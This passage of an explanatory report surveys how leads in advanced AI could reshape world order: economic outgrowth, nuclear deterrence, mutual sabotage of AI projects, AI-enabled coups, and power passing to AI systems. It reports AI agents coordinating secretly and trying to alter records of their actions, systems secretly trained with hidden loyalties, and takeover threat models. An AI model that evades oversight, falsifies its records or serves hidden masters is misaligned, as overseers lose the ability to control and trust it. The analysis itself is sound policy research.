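Leaving the world economy to pursue this plan would set back any country. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world's output could still recover and pull ahead, and if its economy was doubling every year, the loss might be brief. The leader might also separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms of trade.

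He finds the objection about copying much harder to answer. In his best example, American AI could design new robots, but most of the machines and workers needed to build them are in other countries. It is therefore profitable to sell the AI's services to German companies, whose workers follow its instructions and build the robots in Germany. Those robots then build more robots there. Soon most of the new industry is outside the United States, although American software made it possible.

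Washington could ban such sales, but it would be making the United States poorer to make other countries even poorer, against the wishes of its own companies and many of its voters. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, or a group of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Allies have begun to do so in a small way with export controls on chips. They might hesitate, though, because if 51% of the world outgrew the other 49% this way, its members would see how to do the same to each other.

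Davidson says he holds his conclusions lightly, and he is least sure how fast technology would spread. The economic route seems to require years of secrecy, discipline and sacrifice, and companies get little practice in any of these during an AI race.

Speed could make up for some of this. Davidson considers how one company with $1 trillion of factories and robots could outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. It would need to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion. If its machines could copy themselves every month, this would take nine months, which might be less than its lead in AI. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after human-level AI arrived, so the company would need nearly nine years, during which its competitors would also be growing. He later added that AI at the end of a software explosion, which would be beyond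 human level, might shorten the doubling time enough.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Once the leader runs out of new technology to discover, other countries can copy what it has and catch up. But if the leader produced 90% of world output at its peak and used that time to claim 90% of the solar system's energy, copying its technology later would not take that energy away. Whether it could defend the claim, and whether rivals would let it launch the equipment, are military questions.

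### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies why one country pulled ahead of its rivals in each of three industrial revolutions. He finds that the winner was the country that spread a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools or computers, most widely through its economy. He argues that this spread matters more than having the best inventions or dominating the most advanced new industry, which is the usual explanation.

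In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day. The United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany because manufacturers of sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment all adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who knew how to install the new equipment. A century later, Japan took much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, but it didn't become the leading economy that many Americans expected. Ding argues that this was because American businesses of every kind made better use of computers.

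These cases weaken the argument that a lead in AI would become a lead in production. A country could have the best model and still fall behind one whose hospitals, farms and machine shops used last year's model well. This is easy to imagine because published models lag the best ones by four months, and a model that old is good enough for most uses. Ding doesn't think China has the advantage here. He argues that outsiders overrate its technological power because they look at its best companies, while new methods spread slowly through the rest of its economy. China's industrial robots may be an exception.

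Ding chose only three cases, all from periods in which technology took decades to spread. Rivals had plenty of time to copy an invention, so inventing it was bound to matter less than using it. They would not have that time if a surge made the leader's AI a thousand times as capable within months. AI could also do the work of ordinary engineers, who were scarce in the 1890s. It would help less with other causes of slow adoption, such as factory owners' reluctance to replace machines they have just bought.

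Ding's evidence is therefore a good guide to what would happen if AI keeps advancing at about its present pace, but a much weaker guide to an intelligence explosion. Another limit is that he studies economic power, which can take a generation to affect the balance between states, while a few weapons can change it very quickly.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years, the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, but it didn't dominate the world. During that time, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

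The American lead failed at the third step of the chain, because the factories couldn't produce enough bombs. The United States had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 the year after that. In 1948, a crew of 39 needed two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate.

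The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the Soviets the American design, and their first bomb was nearly a copy of it.

Software doesn't have the same production problem. A country with one superhuman AI hacker can run as many copies as its chips allow and send them anywhere on the internet in seconds. But it would have the 1948 production problem with drones, missiles and underwater sensors, which have to be physically built.

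Whether a country uses a decisive strategic advantage depends on who is in charge as well as on what the country is able to do. By the early 1950s, the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had very few. Some American officials called for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and computer networks

Any country that wanted to dominate Russia or China today would first have to deal with their nuclear weapons. Both keep some on submarines and some on trucks that can drive away from a known position, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities.

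Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even nuclear deterrence. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, huge numbers of tiny drones could sabotage them, and better missile defences could stop any remaining missiles.

An attacker that found almost all of a country's nuclear weapons could still face retaliation from the rest. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 60% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it needs a 99.9% chance against each one. A single modern missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads. On land, an attack that destroyed 95% of a force of 600 warheads, about the size of China's in 2025, would leave 30.

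Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so finding submarines depends largely on sound. AI can pick out a faint engine noise from a mass of recordings, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it. Covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, and the rival could see them being laid, then cut them or feed them false signals. Mobile missiles are easier to find, since satellites and drones can watch roads continuously. But in the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner himself uses as an example, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and investigators later couldn't confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Both sensors and decoys have improved a great deal since 1991.

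The security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed, stress that nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. A general could run a million simulations and still not know whether the simulated submarine behaved like the real one. They consider a 95% effective strike a massive gamble and doubt that AI could get a planner much closer to certainty. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for most weapons to reach, however well AI aims them.

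They think a cyberattack is the most plausible route, because an attacker that disabled the networks linking leaders to their weapons wouldn't have to find each submarine. Chan and colleagues also say that a modest military lead could become decisive in cyberspace. Of the steps from a lead in AI to lasting power, a cyberattack needs the fewest factories and benefits the most from a short lead. But a single attack could fail everywhere at once if the defenders had changed one piece of software the week before. Nuclear states have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the people who would normally give it, and British submarine captains carry sealed letters from the prime minister.

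A defender can also react while the attacker is getting ready. It can send more submarines to sea, move its launchers more often, build more warheads or plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack. These measures are cheap compared with a system that could find all its weapons, but planning to fire on detection raises the risk of launching by mistake. A defender that doubted its forces would survive might adopt that plan anyway, or might give in to a bluff.

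For these reasons, a country with a lead of months looks very unlikely to be able to disarm a large nuclear power. Success is harder to rule out with a lead of several years, because nobody can say what a few decades' worth of progress in sensors and drones would do. Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from economic competition, though, because no government could believably threaten nuclear war over customers lost to foreign companies. And more than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, so a country with a large lead in AI could gain a great deal of power over most of the others even if it failed to disarm Russia or China.

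## The world orders that could follow

Even if the country with the best AI couldn't disarm its nuclear rivals, it might still change how the world is run. People who study the question describe six main outcomes, and one could lead to another. For example, a standoff between rivals might end in a treaty, or a dominant state might fall to a coup.

| Outcome | Least capable AI that could bring it about | What could make it last |
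|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | Superintelligence, if it has to overcome nuclear rivals | Seizing resources, or banning other countries' projects |
| Rivals who threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Current AI, if governments fear what comes next | Data centres that stay easy to find and damage |
| Rule by a company or small group | AI that can replace soldiers and officials | Machines that obey only the group |
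| Power spread among many states and firms | Current AI, improved and widely copied | Cheap hardware and fast copying |
| Joint international control | Current AI, if governments fear what comes next | Inspections that catch secret projects |
| Power held by AI systems | Reliable AI that does most jobs, or superintelligence for a sudden takeover | People's dependence on machines they can't replace |

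### RAND's eight scenarios

Much of the work on these outcomes comes from RAND, an American research organization. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, sort possible futures by how many developers build AGI and who gains from it:

| Who gains | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | A coalition of democracies leads | "The New '90s": the United States is far ahead |
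| America's rivals | "Cold War 2" | "Authoritarian Advantage": China leads |
| Neither | "The Wild Frontier": almost anyone can build AGI | "The AGI Coup": AI systems take control |
| Nobody, because work on AGI stops | "The Corked Bottle": a treaty that both sides partly evade | "Mushroom Cloud Computing": China takes drastic action to avoid falling behind, and war may follow |

Pavel and colleagues reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios, discussed them with 26 experts and then revised them. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects, so the table does not show which is most likely. Most of the experts specialized in AI, and they may have overlooked political or economic causes.

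The table also reflects an American point of view. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up with roughly equal AI, economies and armed forces. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's rivals because the United States has lost its lead.

### One dominant state

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give someone a decisive lead, and he wants the United States and its allies to have it. "The New '90s" describes how this might happen. AI turns out to be better at attack than defence, so the American government takes direct control of its development. Other countries build comparable systems more than a year later and need years longer to put them to use.

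In "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads by adopting AI more widely, replacing low-skilled workers with robots and selling surveillance systems abroad. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AI could also solve an old problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear. But chatbots already flatter their users, and an AI would probably flatter a dictator too if he rewarded agreeable answers.

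Dominance would last only if the leading state used its advantage before others caught up, perhaps by forbidding them to build superintelligence. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI might not convert easily into power. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and such tasks might not always exist.

The attempt could also be more dangerous than the prize is worth. Jim Mitre, who directed RAND's research on global risks at the time, grants in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a crash programme makes perfect sense if the only aim is an American lead. But he warns that it might spur China to race. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts rough numbers on the danger:

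| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it tries | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it tries | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Several powers in balance | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

This leaves a 58% chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity. These are one person's guesses, and the 58% figure depends heavily on the belief that racing makes people neglect safety. If a bid for dominance were as safe as a balance of power, the chance would fall to 25%.

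The post also points out that secrecy is easier for governments willing to confine their researchers and watch them around the clock. A contest for secret dominance may therefore favour less free countries, which is a problem for anyone who wants to race on behalf of democracy.

A looser kind of dominance wouldn't require superintelligence. The United States was the leading power of the 1990s even though it couldn't disarm Russia, and a long lead in less advanced AI could put a country in a similar position.

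### Rivals who can sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to stop any state that tries to dominate them. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta.

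Their argument starts with a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival might control the machine and dominate everyone, or fail to control it and endanger everyone. Either possibility gives the state a reason to wreck the project first, and data centres are much easier to damage than to build. It could respond with increasingly hostile steps:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is training, where, and how far it has got.
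2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or bribed employees tamper with the data or the training process so that the model turns out worse. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it.
4. **Physical attacks.** Armed forces destroy data centres.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

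Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Under MAIM, a country that tries to build superintelligence alone expects to lose the project before finishing it, much as a country that launches a nuclear first strike expects to be destroyed in return. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond, and to put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

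In their executive summary, included in the forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". That argument is hard to reconcile with Wang's statement in November 2026 that the industry's path is not inevitable, unless he thinks governments can change what companies can't.

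Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Satellite images can show a data centre but not an improvement in the software inside it. In a 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that spies could learn of such improvements by hacking the phones and internal messaging systems used by AI companies' thousands of employees. That is plausible now, but spying would get harder if AI systems replaced most of the employees.

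Timing an attack is just as difficult. A state that attacks too early would hit what is still an ordinary business, but waiting too long risks facing a finished superintelligence. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, a government that spent three weeks deciding would give its rival about seven months of progress at today's pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the limit at the point where AI takes over its own development, before superintelligence exists. They add that deterrence worked during the Cold War even though its limits were often vague. But AI research is being automated gradually. By Anthropic's rating, the share of its research that Claude "leads" rose from below 1% to 26% in six months, and no day in that period was clearly the one when a foreign power should have attacked.

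Sabotage could also start a war. Suppose a government thinks that nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination by its rival, and that bombing a data centre would have a 10% chance of causing one. Even a bombing that was certain to work would be worth the risk only if the project had more than a 20% chance of leading to domination. If quiet hacking has only a 1% chance of causing a war, the threshold falls to 2%. Threats to bomb are therefore hard to believe without good evidence that the project is dangerous, while hacking can seem worthwhile on suspicion alone. The likely result is constant low-level sabotage, with some risk that one attack goes further than anyone intended.

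MAIM's defenders can reply that the alternatives are worse, since a rival might otherwise dominate the world or lose control of its AI. CNAS already advises Washington to take some of the same steps. It recommends running an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from building AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

Other researchers at RAND want a less dangerous form of stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without racing to AGI or slowing it down. In the Cold War, a country that could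 survive a first strike had less reason to launch its own missiles in a panic. But better-protected data centres are also harder to sabotage, so this resilience would gradually weaken MAIM.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI and suggests that rivals could have a reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI if the combined danger from misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control grows for both sides.

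Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires only that states fear superintelligence, so it could begin well before anyone builds one. It would last only while training required large sites that rivals could sabotage. Better software reduces the number of chips a project needs, which makes the project easier to hide.

### Rule by a company or a small group

In their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy.

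Anyone who seizes power today needs thousands of helpers, and the helpers can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

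Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to about 82%. Soldiers in a real plot influence each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller plot is still much easier to keep secret.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for helpers:

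- Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve one person while they appeared to follow the law. If those systems helped build the next generation, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

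The same machines could keep the group in power. Britain's East India Company ruled much of India for about a century with an army that was at one point larger than Britain's. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and after many of them rebelled in 1857, the British government took over. An automated army wouldn't rebel over pay or religion. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a state's main functions could similarly leave a ruler with fewer people to win over.

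A president or general would not need superintelligence to do this, because the state already has weapons, prisons and police. AI that could reliably replace the people who run them might be enough. A company would need much more capable AI, since a government can send police to its offices and cut off its electricity.

The plotters would also need the army to give machines control of its weapons without building in safeguards, and legislators, judges and generals all have good reasons to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI that refuses illegal orders, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop a few people from keeping the best systems to themselves. A government in a race may put these protections off. A single national project, like the one in "The New '90s", would make foreign theft harder but a coup easier, because the plotters would have fewer organizations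 to take over.

### Power spread among many states and firms

Developers who publish their models often favour a world in which no state or company controls AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer to spread AI widely and strengthen society's defences, because concentrating the technology creates its own dangers. This outcome fits their expectation that AI will spread gradually, and systems only somewhat better than today's could bring it about.

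Power can stay spread out only if those behind the leader catch up quickly and the hardware stays affordable. An intelligence explosion that only one company could afford would end that distribution of power. Pavel and colleagues also assume, in their scenario of a democratic coalition, that defensive uses of AI keep up with offensive ones, so that a new system doesn't suddenly upset the military balance.

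If powerful AI spreads widely, dangerous people could get it too. If each owner of a powerful system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, ten owners together have about a 10% chance of causing one in a decade. With 1,000 owners, the chance is 63% in one year. In "The Wild Frontier", governments wear themselves out responding to criminals, companies and hostile states that all have AGI.

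More owners also mean more defenders, but this helps more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in computer security could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

### What China says it wants

In official statements, the Chinese government calls for a world in which no country monopolizes AI. In October 2023, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups of countries. In July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested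 Shanghai as the headquarters.

A country that is behind gains from equal access, so these statements don't show what China would do with a lead. But they appeal to many countries that expect to buy AI from others and don't want Washington to decide what they can have.

At home, the Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese developers aren't guided by it the way Silicon Valley is, and may never be. If that is right, some Americans who argue for racing to AGI overestimate how much China prioritizes it.

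Chinese experts disagree among themselves. In 2023, Zhu Songchun, who leads an AI institute in Beijing, urged the government to treat AGI as it had treated the atomic bomb and the first Chinese satellite. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said AGI is his company's goal. Before the current AI boom, the political scientist Yan Xuetong predicted that digital technology would produce a world with two leading powers, China and the United States, whose nuclear weapons would keep their rivalry from turning into open war.

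Other Chinese scientists are closer to Western advocates of restraint. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan signed a statement with Geoffrey Hinton and others that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories signed it as individuals, but some of the Chinese ones advise their government.

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) identifies two interests the governments share. Both governments want to avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding, and neither can protect itself alone from terrorists or runaway AI systems. But according to the paper, they are likely to cooperate only if both make a deliberate diplomatic effort.

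### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries will have to live with a world order that others build. Matan Chorev, who oversees RAND's work on global risks, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that AI will frustrate emerging powers' hopes of becoming more independent. Building frontier AI takes chips, computing power, money, talent and energy, and no emerging power has all of these. He expects the gap between emerging powers and great powers to grow.

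Chorev also thinks the great powers will find dominance harder than they hoped, because they still depend on others for supplies and customers. The Netherlands and Taiwan have a hold on chip production, and South Korea makes most of the memory chips, so together they could slow almost anyone's AI programme. But all three rely on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to use that power against it.

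Gulf states have energy and money, and American companies are building data centres there. Under MAIM, those data centres could become targets in a conflict between other countries.

Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries had data centres specialized for AI. The Philippines earns roughly 8% of its national income from call centres and other outsourced office work. If foreign AI takes over that work, which it could do without being superintelligent, the income may move to the companies that own the AI, where the Philippine government can't easily tax it.

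During the Cold War, smaller countries could sometimes play one side against the other. In 1956, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union eventually provided funding instead. In "Cold War 2", Washington and Beijing compete to supply other countries with AI, but each tries to make its customers dependent. A government could switch lenders more easily than it could replace an AI system that runs its tax office and power grid. Published models would give it more freedom if it could afford the chips to run them.

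### Joint international control

Several of the experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed wanted a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that many countries fund together. One international body would build the most advanced AI, and members would share the benefits. Other experts doubted that rivals would agree and preferred a permanent lead for the United States and its allies.

The United States proposed something like this for atomic energy. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations:

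1. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines.
2. Its inspectors could go wherever they needed to.
3. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment.
4. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and give up those it had.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs first, then work out how to check compliance. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

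Both plans required one side to trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could check whether anyone was secretly building more. Meanwhile, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and Soviet scientists started up their first reactor that December.

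A plan for AI would raise the same question of who gives up what first. China would be reluctant to let inspectors map its data centres while American companies kept their lead, and the United States would be reluctant to stop before seeing those data centres. The bargain is easier than in 1946 in one respect, because both countries already have advanced AI and are months apart. They could also move in small matched steps, such as each opening ten data centres to inspectors and then another ten.

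A joint laboratory would not make AI itself safer. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that cooperative development works best if there is plenty of time and AI is fairly easy to control. If AI is very hard to control, an international project could fail as badly as a national one.

Outsiders might object to the people in charge. In one version in the *Outcomes* post, the nuclear powers build a superintelligence that serves their own governments. The other 180 or so countries would have little reason to call that joint control.

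### Power passing to AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to take power from whoever builds it. According to "The AGI Coup", by Pavel and colleagues, this could happen only if the systems had aims that conflict with ours, human supervision failed, and the systems worked together and were strong enough to overcome governments.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the middle two. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to alter the records of their actions. But their task was a hacking test, and breaking into a company is far easier than defeating a state that fights back. A sudden takeover probably requires superintelligence, or at least systems much better at long-term planning than any we have seen.

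Power could also pass to AI slowly, without any rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, that incentive weakens. Some oil-rich governments already get most of their income without taxing their citizens, and many of them give citizens little say in how they are governed.

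Each decision to delegate to AI could be sensible. A bank might let AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and an army might let AI choose targets because people are too slow. Pavel and colleagues note that people tend to defer to automated judgments, particularly when they are in a hurry or can't easily check the answer. After enough of these decisions, officials might formally be in charge of systems they no longer understand.

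People could lose influence over their institutions even if AI only became cheap and reliable across most jobs. The loss would last because switching the systems off could stop food deliveries, hospitals and payments. People have delegated power to bureaucracies and markets for centuries and still managed to reform them, which is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be total. However, the people inside those institutions could strike, leak documents or resign, and they would lose that influence if AI replaced them. Laws that keep people in particular jobs could preserve some of it, but countries that passed them might fall behind others.

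### What war games have found

Researchers ask people to act out these outcomes because nobody can observe them in advance. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. In many, participants play senior American officials, including the national security adviser, during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an immediate emergency and a sign of where AI may be heading.

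| Game | Scale | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| "Viral Uplift" | Ten exercises, 119 participants | An accidentally released virus that AI designed causes a pandemic |
| "Societal Warfare" | Seven two-hour games | China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks data centres and other AI infrastructure |

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes both the pandemic game and the other game, in which players struggled to tell protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and physical attack apart quickly enough to respond. They thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. They also found that hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing.

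This is a problem for MAIM. If officials can't quickly work out who attacked a data centre, they may retaliate against the wrong country or fail to retaliate at all. In either case, the threat of retaliation becomes less useful.

Researchers outside RAND developed "Intelligence Rising", a game in which players act as governments and AI companies over many simulated years. In a 2024 review of 43 sessions, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues found that races tended to be destabilizing, that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of governments.

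These games are better at revealing gaps in a plan than at predicting what will happen. Their designers decide how fast AI improves and what the crisis is, and in "Societal Warfare" they also decided that China would attack. The "Viral Uplift" exercises averaged about 12 players each. People may take risks in a two-hour game that they would not take with real lives at stake, and American players may not know how Chinese leaders would react. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another game with the same limits, which was designed to explore how national leaders would make decisions as AGI arrived.

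### Keeping American options open

RAND's 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends preparing for several of these worlds at once. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the seven strategies it compares:

| Strategy | What the United States would do | Where it would probably lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress other countries' projects | One dominant state |
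| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Joint control |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test systems and prepare to recover from accidents | Several powers |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set limits, with checks | Something like today's order |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop everyone else's, by force if necessary | Today's order, with the United States enforcing the limits |
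| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements | The survival of some people after everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on competition and quick trial and error to make AI safe | Whatever competition produces |

The best choice depends on five unknowns: how close serious danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. If danger is close and restraint is possible, a moratorium looks better. If restraint is impossible but suppression would work, "deterrence" is the remaining way to stop the technology. This strategy goes well beyond MAIM because the United States would give up its own frontier AI too.

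Under RAND's recommendation, which it calls "Freedom of Action", the government would spend money now on AI safety, on ways to monitor frontier systems and verify agreements, on modernizing its security agencies, and on helping citizens and firms cope with disruption. Clark thinks current American policy is closer to acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

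Some of these options conflict, however. Chip controls that protect an American lead make China less willing to develop AI jointly, and sharing enough information to build trust would weaken that lead. Some options also expire sooner than others. The United States could decide to accelerate almost overnight, but a moratorium needs inspectors and monitoring equipment that would take years to develop. If the government delays funding these until the danger is obvious, it may have only the faster and more forceful strategies left.
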